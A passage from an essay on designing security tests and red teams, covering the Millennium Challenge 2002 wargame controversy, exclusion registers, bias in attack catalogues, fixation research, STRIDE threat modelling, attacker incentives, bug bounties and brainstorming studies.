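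The experiment went on with Blue's fleet largely restored. From 29 July, the exercise director gave instructions directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. According to messages that Van Riper reproduces, the controllers had Red's air-defence radars switched on so that Blue could strike them, and planned to turn the defences off in the simulation if the strikes didn't work. On 5 August, they scripted the surrender of two islands because Blue lacked the forces to attack all four. Blue couldn't find the Red commander, so the controllers scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

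Van Riper concluded that Blue had not beaten a thinking enemy, and that the experiment could count only as training. Gary Anderson and Dave Dilegge, who worked on red teams for the experiment, agree with him. In *Six Rules for Wargaming* (2015), they write that the organisers restored Blue several times, each time taking capabilities away from Red, until Blue could compete. The controllers had promised that the analysis would record the earlier runs, but it did not.

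General William Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, defended the restrictions at a press briefing (U.S. Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). He said he had brought in Van Riper for being controversial, but Van Riper had treated an experiment like an exercise. An exercise measures how well troops perform, while this experiment was meant to try out ideas. It also had to fit around real aircraft and troops. If Red had contaminated a landing zone, a real commander would have waited for the chemicals to clear, but Kernan could not wait because the transport planes were available for only 36 hours.

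He also disputed the sinking. The live ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the simulation copied their positions, so Blue's fleet appeared just off the enemy shore instead of over the horizon. Controllers had switched off the simulated ships' self-defence systems after they started firing at civilian traffic. The navy told him it never fights this way. A reporter objected that fighting in crowded coastal waters was just what the navy said it wanted to do. Major General Dean Cash, who ran the experiments, didn't think that was a fair description of the test.

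Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a sceptical account by a naval history blogger, adds that early Red victories followed by restarts are common in military exercises, because nobody wants to send thousands of troops home on the third day. The blogger suspects that Van Riper exploited the artificial starting positions, but found three conflicting versions of the sinking and had no way to choose between them.

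Kernan's point about the ships is a good one, and Van Riper's correction doesn't answer it, since removing the air-launched hits doesn't change how close the fleet was to the shore. Nobody can say how many ships a real fleet would have lost. But the position of the ships can't explain why Blue's staff missed the preparations for the strike. Cash told reporters that the controllers had seen the strike coming while the staff had "absolutely no idea", although Blue's commander had sensed something. Cash also said of operational net assessment that "obviously, it failed".

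The command's defence of what came after the restart was weaker. Kernan insisted that his people had preconceived nothing, but the command later conceded that the controllers had constrained Red to the point of scripting the end, which guaranteed a Blue victory. *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002), a favourable article by one of the command's analysts, reports that most participants judged the experiment a success. Anderson and Dilegge recall the deputy commander describing the concepts as "validated". Kernan was more careful. He put forward two of the four main concepts and held back operational net assessment, so the failure somewhat influenced the conclusions.

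### Why a test needs limits

Safety is the obvious reason to limit a red team's scope. Kernan could not put troops in real danger to suit Red's plan, and no warehouse owner should let testers start a fight with a guard.

Limits also make a question answerable. A team can't establish in a week whether a warehouse is secure, but it can measure how many minutes a guard takes to reach the loading door after an alarm on a weekday night. If the guard takes too long, the owner knows what to fix. The critics of Millennium Challenge also want narrower tests. Anderson and Dilegge's first rule is not to combine a seminar game, an experiment and a live exercise, because the result has too many variables to analyse any of them.

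A test can safely have a narrow scope as long as its conclusion is equally narrow and someone tests the rest. The May 2012 review at Y-12 was a reasonable test of whether the alarm system would detect intruders. The trouble started when officials used the result to defend the security of the site.

It also matters who sets the limits. Joint Forces Command's concept developers oversaw the controllers and the Red and Blue sides, and also ran the analysis. Anderson and Dilegge object that this let the organisers overrule any result that reflected badly on the concept. Some of the restrictions had good reasons, but an outsider could not easily tell which, because the developers would have wanted them with or without a good reason.

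### Tests built from past attacks

An owner can save effort and avoid arguments by drawing the scope from a catalogue of known attacks. Different teams can then repeat the same attacks and compare results, and managers can't credibly call a method unrealistic if thieves used it last year.

A catalogue of attacks includes only those that have been tried, noticed and recorded. Suppose that thieves enter 100 warehouses by breaking a wall and another 100 with a copied key, taking a little stock each time. Owners notice every broken wall but only one in ten of the thefts with a key. The catalogue then lists 100 broken walls and 10 copied keys, and an owner who divides the testers' time in the same proportion will have them spend ten times as long on walls as on keys.

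The bias is worst when the entries come from the monitor's own alarm records, because the owner is then testing the monitor with attacks it has already caught. For example, if somebody opens and recloses a seal without leaving a trace, that attack won't appear on a list of known seal attacks.

Y-12 had a kind of catalogue of past security problems. Apart from two general management reports, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General lists seven earlier inspections, most of them at Y-12 or the surrounding Oak Ridge site. They had found laptops in restricted areas, a mislabelled hard drive, gun ports too small for the guards' sights, dogs that failed to find explosives, falsified training records, guards who had seen the scenarios before a test, and 16 foreign construction workers who had entered with false papers. Four of the seven inspections began with an allegation or a tip, but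 apparently nobody had reported that officers were silencing alarms without looking outside.

A designer who copied that list in the spring of 2012 would have tested badges, dogs and laptops. A more thoughtful designer might have noticed how many entries concerned the guards, and included the guards in the scope. A catalogue of past attacks is more useful for finding such patterns than as a list of tests to copy. The designer can ask which part of the monitor each attack exploited, and then look at the parts with no entries.

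Assumptions about the attacker can have a similar bias. In Millennium Challenge, Red had to document in detail every capability it wanted, while the organisers gave Blue, in a war set in 2007, a missile that the navy did not expect to receive until 2008. The controllers' intelligence staff also believed that once Blue had destroyed Red's main communications, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept, even though Blue's database already contained information about Van Riper's couriers. In effect, the staff assumed that the enemy would use the channels Blue was good at monitoring.

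### Keeping an exclusion register

An exclusion register records in writing everything a test leaves out, the reason for each omission, and who decided on it. Van Riper's account of Millennium Challenge comes close to being one. For most of the restrictions, he gives the reason the controllers gave him and rates how much the restriction would distort an assessment of the concepts.

| What Red could not do | Reason the controllers gave | Effect on the assessment, in Van Riper's view |
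|---|---|---|
| Start significant attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. | Too few Blue staff to operate around the clock | Significant |
| Attack Blue's forces on their way to the Gulf | Blue could not adjust its orders before the start | Moderate |
| Have terrorists shoot down a transport aircraft | The computer that processed deployments had limited memory | Moderate to significant |
| Use chemical weapons | It did not fit the personality written for the Red commander | Significant |
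| Follow its own commander's decisions after 29 July | Blue was not ready for landings that had to match live events | Very significant |

A limit on computer memory is an honest reason to exclude something, and it clearly has nothing to do with whether a real enemy would shoot at transport aircraft. The ban on chemical weapons is more troubling because officials gave three different reasons for it. On 29 July, the controllers said that such an attack was out of character. On 1 August, they said that Blue's response would need a higher security classification than the exercise had. In September, Kernan cited the 36 hours of aircraft time. All three may be true, but an exclusion whose reason keeps changing should be re-examined.

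Van Riper wrote his list after the event, and he was an aggrieved party. An owner should write one before the test and have both the testers and the people responsible for the monitor agree to it.

The first step is to list everything the monitor depends on, including things that belong to other people. For the warehouse, that means the sensors, their power supply, the cameras, the guard's patience, the alarm company's willingness to telephone, the police, the neighbour's wall and the honesty of anyone with a key. The owner can find most of these by following one alarm from the sensor to the arrival of a police car. The owner then writes down what has to be true of each one for the monitor to work, in terms specific enough to test. For example, "the guard goes to look at the fifth alarm of the night as carefully as at the first" can be checked, while "the guard checks alarms" is too vague.

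Every assumption that the main test won't cover goes into the register. Part of it might look like this:

| Assumption left out of the test | Reason | Who decided | What happens instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard still investigates the fifth alarm | Real false alarms could cost the site its police response | Head of security | Testers send alarms to the desk only, by agreement with the alarm company |
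| Nobody can cut through the shared wall unheard | The neighbour has not consented | Company lawyer | A builder estimates the time needed, and testers drill a sample wall beside the same type of sensor |
| The alarm company won't disarm the system for a convincing caller | Its contract forbids such calls | Purchasing manager | The company supplies the results of its own tests, or the item stays open |
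| No employee with a key accepts a bribe | The test could harm an employee | Personnel director | Managers trace what one key holder could do alone, and who would notice |

The last column can contain a test or an argument. For example, testers can show that one key opens the door and disables the alarm without bribing an employee to use it. If an item has neither a test nor an argument, it stays open, and the final figure should reflect that. If the testers have measured detection at 0.95 and response at 0.6 but have left out assessment, the chance of stopping an intruder is between 0 and 0.57. That range is wide, but the owner can see from it that assessment should be tested next.

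Checking each assumption separately can miss failures that occur together, so the owner should sort the register by what each exclusion relies on. For example, three entries might cover a broken camera, a fence sensor that gives false alarms, and a rule against testers approaching the patrol. If all three rely on a guard going to look, the guard is the most urgent thing to test. Entries also need an expiry date. One federal official at Y-12 told the inspectors that managers might never repair some equipment because of the cost, so temporary measures would become permanent.

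Some signs that a scope is too narrow are visible before the test begins, and others only while it is running:

- The scope ends exactly where one department's budget or one company's contract ends.
- The test finishes when an alarm sounds, and nobody has to do anything about it.
- The attackers must prove that they could have each tool, while the defenders may assume that theirs work.
- Every scenario comes from a list of earlier incidents.
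- The organisers change the rules after an attack succeeds, and the changes always favour the same side.
- Nobody can say who excluded the staff, the suppliers or the building next door.

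## Why skilled testers and real attackers think of different attacks

Even with a wide scope, a team can test only the attacks that somebody thinks of. Testers' years of practice help with most problems but can also cause fixation, in which a familiar solution or example keeps people from seeing a different and often easier one. Psychologists have studied fixation since the 1940s, mostly with puzzles and design exercises, and only recently with people who break into computer systems.

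### How a familiar solution hides a shorter one

In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked volunteers to solve arithmetic problems about jars of water. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, give an example: with jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, measure out 100. The answer is to fill the largest jar, then pour off enough to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice:

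127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100.

The same recipe solved several more problems. The next problem had jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The recipe still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does 23 − 3. Most people who had practised the recipe kept using it, while people who hadn't practised it almost always took the shortcut. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, the recipe fails and the answer is 28 − 3. Textbooks usually report that 64% of the practised group couldn't solve this problem, compared with 5% of the others.

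Crooks and McNeil gave people between 0 and 40 practice problems and found that flexibility fell steadily as practice increased. They were checking Luchins's view that extra practice didn't make the habit worse.

Testers may stick to sophisticated attacks partly because it seems sensible or polite. In another water-jar experiment, researchers told some participants that one long formula would solve all six problems. These participants worked quickly and missed the shortcuts. They tended to say they had kept to the formula because it was convenient or because they thought the researchers wanted them to. An owner who asks testers to "try to defeat the sensors" may similarly lead them to focus on the sensors, even if the written scope allows much more.

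Jar puzzles are new to the people who solve them, so *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) used chess to study real experts. The researchers showed strong players a position and asked for the shortest win. The position contained a famous five-move checkmate that every good player knows and a less familiar three-move one. The players quickly saw the famous checkmate, and many never found the shorter one. When the researchers changed the position so that the famous checkmate no longer worked, players of the same strength found the shorter one. The familiar solution lowered experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker.

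However, the strongest players were the least affected, so expertise is only part of the problem, and hiring less skilled testers would be a poor remedy.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, describe chess players who thought they were looking for a better solution, but eye-tracking showed that they kept looking at the parts of the board that mattered to their first idea. Testers may also sincerely believe they considered alternatives when their attention stayed on their first idea, so asking them is an unreliable way to judge a test.

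Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, confirmed the effect in their own eye-tracking study, but found that all the experts and most of the novices avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder. So a familiar attack that fails should harm a test less than one that works. A tester who gets into the warehouse by his usual method has no reason to notice a simpler one.

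Something similar happened in a small hacking experiment. Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025), in *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security*, hid eight flags in a web application and let students search for as long as they liked. Six of the 17 students stopped because they believed they had found everything, but they had found about 25% fewer flags than the rest. Experience didn't seem to prevent this. Students also tended to look for another flaw of the kind they had just found. But the experiment didn't control which students felt satisfied, so those who stopped early may have differed from the others in some other way.

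### Copied flaws and overlooked subtractions

A single example can also cause fixation, even without practice. In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith asked designers to sketch a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable coffee cup that wouldn't spill. Some also saw a drawing of an existing solution with deliberate flaws. Those designers tended to copy its features, including ones the instructions had told them to avoid.

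Later experiments gave mixed results. Terry Purcell and John Gero found fixation in mechanical engineers but little of it in industrial designers. Engineering academics who teach design also copied from an example and were only partly aware of it. Warnings don't work reliably, since people in several experiments copied features they had been specifically told to avoid. But *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods* (2013) reports that teaching 12 student teams about fixation reduced it on the problems Jansson and Smith had used.

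A red team sees many such examples. The owner may hand over last year's report or a catalogue of past attacks before the team has come up with any ideas. The design experiments suggest that the team will then produce variations on those attacks, though the experiments did not involve attacking anything.

Gabrielle Adams and colleagues described a different blind spot in 2021. They gave people a Lego building whose roof rested on a single brick at one corner, and offered a dollar for making it strong enough to hold a heavier brick. Each added brick cost ten cents. The cheapest solution was to remove the corner brick and let the roof sit on the wall below. Only 41% of people removed anything, but when the instructions mentioned that removing bricks was free, 61% did. People could mostly have worked that out without the reminder, so many of them had probably not thought of removing a brick.

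FORRT's *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, a page in a register of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work, which succeeded. Participants produced 1,155 ideas that added something and 297 that took something away, about one in five of the total.

Some attacks are simple because they leave out a step. The art thief who hides in a broom cupboard doesn't need to break in, but a tester who starts with a plan for breaking in may keep adding tools to it rather than drop the break-in. The gallery burglars, however, added steps by setting off false alarms. A tendency to overlook subtraction can therefore explain only some of the missed attacks, and none of Adams's tasks involved security.

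### What analysts miss when they list threats

Security teams try to overcome the limits of imagination by following a method. One of the best known is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in 1999. The name is an acronym for six kinds of threat, which can apply to the warehouse as well as to software.

| Category | Meaning | Example at the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
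| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A thief telephones the alarm company as the owner |
| Tampering | Changing something without permission | Someone tapes a magnet to a door switch so that it never opens |
| Repudiation | Denying an action afterwards | An employee denies turning off the alarm, and everyone shares one code |
| Information disclosure | Learning something secret | A visitor watches a guard type the code |
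| Denial of service | Making something unavailable | False alarms continue until the police stop coming |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining access one shouldn't have | A cleaner's card turns out to open the stockroom |

An analyst first draws the system as a diagram of programs, data stores, outside people or systems, and the data flows between them. A chart then shows which threat categories apply to each element. All six apply to a program. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to a data store or data flow. Only spoofing and repudiation apply to an outside person or system.

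An analyst who leaves the guard off the diagram will therefore list no threats to him. Even if the guard appears as a person, nothing in the chart prompts the analyst to consider how a thief might wear the guard out. Depending on how he drew the diagram, the analyst may still find the same attack by asking how someone could flood the line between the sensor and the desk with alarms.

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, measured how many threats people find using STRIDE. Over three years, 57 master's students in computer science applied it in teams to a newspaper publisher's online system, and two experts compared their reports with a standard catalogue of threats. In the first two years, a team on average found 21 correct threats, missed 39, and made about five incorrect entries. Teams overlooked 64% of the threats in those years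 and 69% in the third year, when the system already had some security controls.

One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer didn't find more. Most students thought the method was easy or of normal difficulty, and they didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. Teams that considered listing threats harder tended to find more of them.

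Even these figures leave out the threats that matter most here, which are the ones the catalogue's compilers hadn't thought of. The experts counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in the catalogue, and as missed only if the catalogue contained it. If the catalogue had no entry for bribing an editor, the experts would have counted a student's proposal to do so as an error.

STRIDE seemed to help. Before using it, every team neglected authentication (checking who a user is), even though the assignment asked for it. Afterwards, the teams thought of protecting passwords in transit and watching for suspicious logins. But the study had no comparison group, and the teams had also had more time to think.

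Newer studies mostly compare ways of applying the method. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) studied industry practitioners. Those who considered risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it until last, and discussed in detail whether an attack was feasible. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished sooner. But when threats are ranked early, analysts who have fixed on sophisticated attackers may give crude attacks a low priority.

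*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared teams that examined the diagram one element at a time with teams that examined the interactions between elements. The second group did better, according to the summary in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024). This fits a warning in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) that analysts using STRIDE can miss threats that arise only between components. At Y-12, the alarms worked, but the guards at their posts didn't act on them.

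STRIDE is also weak on threats that involve people. *Development of a threat modelling framework and a web-based threat modelling tool* (2024) observes that STRIDE deals mainly with technical threats and may not cover social engineering, which means tricking people into helping an attacker. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a competing method, adds that STRIDE's six categories leave out who the actor is and whether they had permission.

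Analysts also narrow the list themselves. In 96 STRIDE analyses of a single system, they wrote down 640 assumptions and used them mainly to exclude threats. Excluding threats this way is often reasonable, and a written assumption can at least go into an exclusion register. But it can shrink the scope again after the owner has approved it.

### Are attackers unusually creative?

Thieves may be more inventive than trained testers, which would explain why they find simple attacks that the testers miss. Psychologists call inventing ways to harm people "malevolent creativity," a term David Cropley, James Kaufman and Arthur Cropley introduced in 2008. In a typical experiment, participants read about someone who has treated them unfairly and list ways to get even, and judges rate how original and harmful the ideas are. Matthijs Baas and colleagues reported in 2019 that people who felt threatened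 by others came up with more harmful ideas.

A grievance may therefore give attackers an advantage over testers, who rarely hate their clients. But the participants in such experiments are mostly ordinary volunteers, and nobody tests their ideas or works out what they would cost, so the experiments can't show whether burglars are better than testers at finding a cheap way into a building.

Adam Dolnik's *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (2007) argues that most terrorist groups keep to guns and bombs and that real innovation is rare. Aum Shinrikyo was an exception that invested heavily in chemical weapons, yet its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 by piercing plastic bags with sharpened umbrellas.

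The hijackers of 11 September 2001 combined old methods in a new way. A little over an hour after the first plane hit, passengers on the fourth, who had learned by telephone what was happening, fought back. An attack that depends on surprise becomes less effective once people know about it, so attackers who already have a reliable method have good reason to stick with it.

Computer criminals reuse methods too. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) analysed records of attacks on more than a million systems. For any version of a program, a single vulnerability accounted for the great majority of attacks, and attackers used an exploit for about two years before replacing it. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) argues that attackers put off developing a new exploit because it takes much more work than reusing an old one.

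These records under-represent new methods, as any catalogue of past attacks does. They also describe criminals who attack many targets, and someone who wants the contents of one particular warehouse may plan more carefully. Still, the evidence that attackers repeat familiar methods is much stronger than the evidence that they are unusually creative.

Attackers don't need to be creative individually if there are enough of them. Suppose each person has a probability p of thinking of the false-alarm trick, independently of everyone else. The chance that at least one of n people thinks of it is

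1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person has a 1% chance of thinking of a particular attack, the chance that at least one person thinks of it is about 5% in a red team of five and more than 99% among 500 thieves. Once one thief succeeds, the others can copy him. The owner then compares the five testers only with the thief who had the idea and overlooks the 499 who didn't.

The testers' chance may be lower than the formula gives, because people with the same training tend to have the same ideas. Thieves also learn from each other, so the ideas of 500 thieves aren't independent either. But both groups fixate, probably on different things. A tester remembers techniques from a course, while a burglar remembers the kind of door that opened last month.

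### What testers and thieves gain

Testers and thieves also want different things. An elegant attack may bring a tester a conference talk, the respect of colleagues or a client who feels he has hired an expert, but a thief gains nothing from elegance. A tester who thinks of both a false-alarm trick and an electronic attack on the sensor may therefore have a reason to spend the week on the electronic attack.

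Invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose the stock in the warehouse is worth $60,000 to a thief. Setting off false alarms costs $400 and works half the time, and the electronic attack costs $50,000 and works nine times in ten. Ignoring the risk of arrest, the thief expects to gain

0.5 × $60,000 − $400 = $29,600

from the false alarms, and only $4,000 from the electronic attack. The tester spends the client's money. If defeating the sensor earns ten times as much professional credit as tiring out a guard, the expected credit is 9 for the sensor and 0.5 for the guard, so the two of them choose opposite attacks.

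The idea that testers behave this way is a conjecture. The nearest evidence concerns motives. Yang and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Madarie in which intellectual challenge and curiosity were the strongest motives for hackers. In their own experiment, students could stop between stages and keep their winnings, or go on and risk losing them. None stopped out of fear of losing the money, although the risk may not have seemed serious with at most $50 at stake. People who enjoy a challenge might neglect an attack that offers none, but neither study examined that.

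Other evidence, however, suggests that skilled testers often choose simple attacks too. NIST found that covert testers usually exploit the most basic weakness available. In *Discovering Cognitive Biases in Cyber Attackers' Network Exploitation Activities* (Aggarwal, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2024), six people from a security company each attacked a practice network three times. At one stage, they could use either a reliable tool that took some effort to set up or a ready-made script that was easy to run but seldom worked. They chose the script about 77% of the time.

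The researchers interpret this as a bias towards whatever comes easily to mind. It might also be sensible to try the easy attack first when failure has few consequences. Either way, these professionals were willing to choose an easy attack when offered one. But they had no audience to impress, and the researchers had supplied both options, so nobody had to think of the easy one.

Scoring rules can lead even testers who don't care about prestige to act differently from a thief. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 40 penetration testers on a simulated company network by the number and severity of their findings. An AI agent working alone in the same network scored 76, well above the average of 27 for the people who worked without AI. But it never got past the outer network, while three of those people did. A tester whose fee depended on such a score could do well by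 collecting flaws in the outer network. Comparing testers paid for novelty with others paid for the number of flaws or for the cheapest successful attack would directly test the effect of incentives.

### From puzzles to professional testers

The size of the fixation effect in a laboratory is a poor guide to its size in a real security test, because the conditions differ. In the laboratory, a person works alone for a few minutes on a puzzle that the experimenter knows has a better answer. A security test lasts days or weeks, several people can question each other's ideas, and nobody knows whether a simpler attack exists. The extra time and the colleagues might reduce fixation, but a deadline and a shared method might make it worse.

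*Are Cyber Attackers Thinking Fast and Slow?* (Gutzwiller, Ferguson-Walter and Fugate, 2019) examined what a small group of professional red teamers said aloud while they worked. It found signs of confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, and of anchoring, the habit of holding on to an early impression. Some of the red teamers fixated on machines they thought were particularly vulnerable.

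The much larger Tularosa study recruited 138 professional red teamers for two days of work on a realistic network. Researchers later reviewed participants' progress messages and found 72 cases of confirmation bias from 28 people. In a typical case, someone judged a machine valuable and still believed this after an attack on it failed. A few people on the second day produced more than half the cases. Most participants showed no such bias in their messages, although the messages include only what people chose to report.

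*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments, each with 19 or 20 skilled attackers. In two of them, the researchers planted files and accounts intended to provoke particular biases, such as persistence on a dead-end path. In the third, they left these out. They have released the recordings, which others could use to see how long a professional stays with a failing idea.

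These studies make it likely that professionals make some of the same errors as everyone else. But the experiments with professionals didn't measure whether they miss a simple attack after a sophisticated one has worked, which is a different error from staying too long with a bad target. For now, the link between chess players and red teams rests on analogy.

The best evidence that testers converge on the same attack comes from the trial by Yu and colleagues. They paired the 40 testers by experience and gave one member of each pair an AI coding assistant. The assisted testers found about 15 flaws each on average, while the others found fewer than six. Thirteen of the 20 assisted testers got into the internal network, 12 of them through the same finance application.

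Two of the unaided testers got in by attacking the network's gateway. Only one assisted tester tried this, and the attempt failed. That tester had explicitly told the assistant to attack the gateway. The unaided group also found 16 flaws that the assisted group missed, 11 of them rated high or critical, although the assisted group found 58 that the unaided group missed.

The finance application may have been the easiest way in, so that sensible attackers would have chosen it with or without an assistant. Only three unaided testers got inside, too few to tell whether this happened. All the assisted testers also used the same AI model, and a mixture of models might have produced more varied attacks. The result still matters to anyone hiring testers, because two teams that rely on the same assistant may bring fewer independent ideas than two teams that don't. Of the 167 people in the researchers'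 survey, nearly all of them in China, 95% had used such tools for penetration testing in the past year.

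## Recruiting testers and eliciting cheap attack ideas

People with similar training tend to have similar ideas, so an owner who wants different attacks can hire testers with different training or change how they are asked for ideas. Either option costs little compared with the test. Most advice on doing this comes from practitioners' experience, but psychologists have tested some of it, usually on problems outside security.

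### Outsiders, cleaners and night guards

Johnston would bar anyone who invented, developed, promoted, sold or manufactured a device from testing it. Assessors who don't want to find vulnerabilities, even if they don't realize it, are unlikely to find any. The warehouse owner shouldn't let the alarm company assess its own alarms, or hire a tester whose next contract depends on the manager who chose the alarms.

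Johnston prefers outside professionals, but they are expensive, and some owners don't want strangers to learn their security weaknesses. In that case he would use employees who don't work in security. He looks for loophole-finders, tinkerers, artists and "smart alecks", people a security manager might consider a problem. His own team included an artist, a former car-body repairman and an industrial psychologist as well as physicists, technicians and students, according to *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005). That team defeated every seal it studied in detail. However, no team of only physicists tested the same seals, so the mix of backgrounds may have had little to do with the team's success.

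Staff who work beside the monitor every day know how people use it. Johnston wants assessors to talk to low-level personnel at length, anonymously if necessary, because managers and vendors can have a wildly unrealistic picture of how it is used. At Y-12, a tester who had talked to the officers beforehand might have learned that they would assume hammering at night was maintenance work.

Familiarity can also make a weakness look normal. A guard who props open the back door every evening to smoke may not think of it as a vulnerability. A tester will probably learn more by asking the guard what he does on a wet night when the alarm goes off than by asking him to list the site's weaknesses.

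For *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), Daniel Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 people who look for security flaws in software. Ten were testers, who examine a program before release, and 15 were hackers, who mostly examine it afterwards. The two groups used similar methods but got different results, largely because their experience had taught them different things about security. The sample is small and the interviewees described their own work, but the study suggests that hiring a second team with the same background and a different method may achieve little.

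### How much another person adds

A bug bounty is a company's open offer to pay people who report flaws in its software. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, analysed the rewards that 35 programmes paid through HackerOne, a website that runs bounties for many companies. The number of rewarded bugs B grew slightly faster than the number of researchers h:

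B ∝ h^1.10.

A programme with twice as many researchers therefore had about 2.14 times as many bugs. Individual researchers, by contrast, had diminishing returns within a programme. The frequency with which someone reached a kth reward fell as k^−1.85, while the total reward rose as k^1.40, so their product, the expected payoff, fell as k^−0.45. This gave researchers good reason to leave for a newer programme, and many did. Reports also fell with time, roughly as t^−0.4, so a programme in its 32nd week would receive a quarter as many reports as in its first.

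Maillart and colleagues conclude that each person brings a particular combination of skills and ways of thinking, and finds few new bugs once that combination is exhausted. They advise companies to put more effort into recruiting newcomers than into keeping people who have already done well.

However, the growth figure doesn't measure what one more researcher would add to a given programme, because large, popular companies attract more researchers and probably also have more bugs to find. The analysis also counts bugs without considering how easy they are to exploit, and *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) notes that the overall benefits remain hard to quantify. The finding that individual researchers run out of bugs they can find is easier to apply. A warehouse owner can't open a break-in test to the public, but can easily replace half the testers each year.

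### Johnston's thirteen steps

Johnston divides a vulnerability assessment into these steps:

1. Understand what the device, system or programme is for and which adversaries it should stop.
2. Find out how people really use it.
3. Play with it.
4. Brainstorm attacks.
5. Play with it again, with those ideas in mind.
6. Edit the list of attacks and rank them.
7. Partly develop the attacks at the top.
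8. Judge which attacks are feasible.
9. Practise the attacks, then demonstrate them.
10. Devise countermeasures.
11. Test the attacks rigorously.
12. Test the countermeasures rigorously.
13. Complete the final report.

He thinks brainstorming is probably the most critical step. Nobody may criticise, reject or ridicule an idea at this stage, and he encourages attacks involving flying monkeys, space aliens and Elvis impersonators, because an absurd idea can lead to a practical one. For example, the flying monkey may lead somebody to wonder whether a toy drone outside a warehouse window would set off the motion sensor.

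Johnston's 2006 talk adds prompts for a team that gets stuck. Members can imagine that one of the security devices has disappeared, work out how the thief would get away, or ask how someone with almost no resources would attack. He also tells them to look hard at unstated assumptions and any widely admired feature. He says managers should stay away, or at least not act as managers.

He also recommends spreading the work over a long period. In his team's experience, assessors do better this way than when they work the same number of hours in a short burst.

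Criticism starts at the sixth step. If two attacks seem equally likely to work, the assessors must prioritize the one that is simpler and needs less skill, knowledge and technology. This rule is rather weak because it only breaks ties. A tester who gives an electronic attack a 60% chance of working and a false-alarm trick a 50% chance can ignore the rule. Johnston's 2005 article has a stronger version, which is to examine simple, low-tech attacks first because they are usually sufficient.

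A short calculation supports both versions. Suppose that trying attack i costs the testers cᵢ, that it works with probability pᵢ independently of the others, and that they want to find one working attack as cheaply as possible. Trying attack 1 before attack 2 costs c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂ on average, and the opposite order costs c₂ + (1 − p₂)c₁. The first is lower whenever

c₁ / p₁ < c₂ / p₂.

Johnston's tie-breaker is to test the cheaper attack first when two attacks are equally likely to work. The cheaper attack often still comes first when it is less likely to work. Suppose the false-alarm trick costs $500 to test and works 30% of the time, while the electronic attack costs $10,000 to test and works 60% of the time. If testing stops after the first success, starting with the false alarms costs 500 + 0.7 × 10,000 = $7,500 on average, and starting with the electronics costs 10,000 + 0.4 × 500 =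 $10,200.

Testers' costs are the wrong guide to priority when an attack takes a thief little effort but is expensive to test. Wearing out a guard's patience may take the thief a few evenings, whereas to test it the owner has to pay testers for weeks and negotiate with the police.

### Groups against people working alone

The usual way to brainstorm is to put everyone in a room, as the advertising executive Alex Osborn recommended. In 1957 he claimed that an average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

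Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, found that people produce more ideas working alone than in groups. They asked 48 German schoolboys for ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. Some worked in groups of four. Others worked alone, and the researchers pooled their ideas in fours and removed duplicates. When the boys expected to be assessed individually, each group produced about 32 different ideas in 15 minutes, and each pooled set contained about 84. The average quality was similar, so the boys working alone also had more good ideas, about 13 against 3. People working alone also did better in 18 of the 22 earlier experiments that the paper lists. The other four found no difference, and all of them used pairs.

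The main cause was waiting for a turn to speak. In their fourth experiment, Diehl and Stroebe put students in separate rooms with a panel of lights showing who was talking. Students who could speak only when everyone else was silent produced about 38 ideas per four people if they could hear each other and 46 if they couldn't. Students who saw the same lights but could ignore them produced about 103. A shortage of speaking time doesn't explain the difference, because the ordinary groups talked for only 73% of the session. The researchers suspect that people can hold only a few ideas in mind while they wait, which keeps them from developing new ones.

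Each condition in that experiment had only three groups of four, but the differences are large and consistent with the earlier work. Johnston partly accepts the point. In his slides, he quotes a psychologist on the advantage of pooling individual lists and says that individuals are creative and groups are not, but he thinks a group is usually necessary to explore attacks fully.

In Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026), a survey of more than 2,000 hackers by a company that runs bug bounties, 72% nevertheless said that hacking in teams gives better results. They may be right about hacking, since teams can divide the work and combine skills, but their opinions are weak evidence about how well teams generate ideas. In a review of the research, Stroebe and Diehl describe an "illusion of group effectivity" that keeps people believing in group discussion despite the results.

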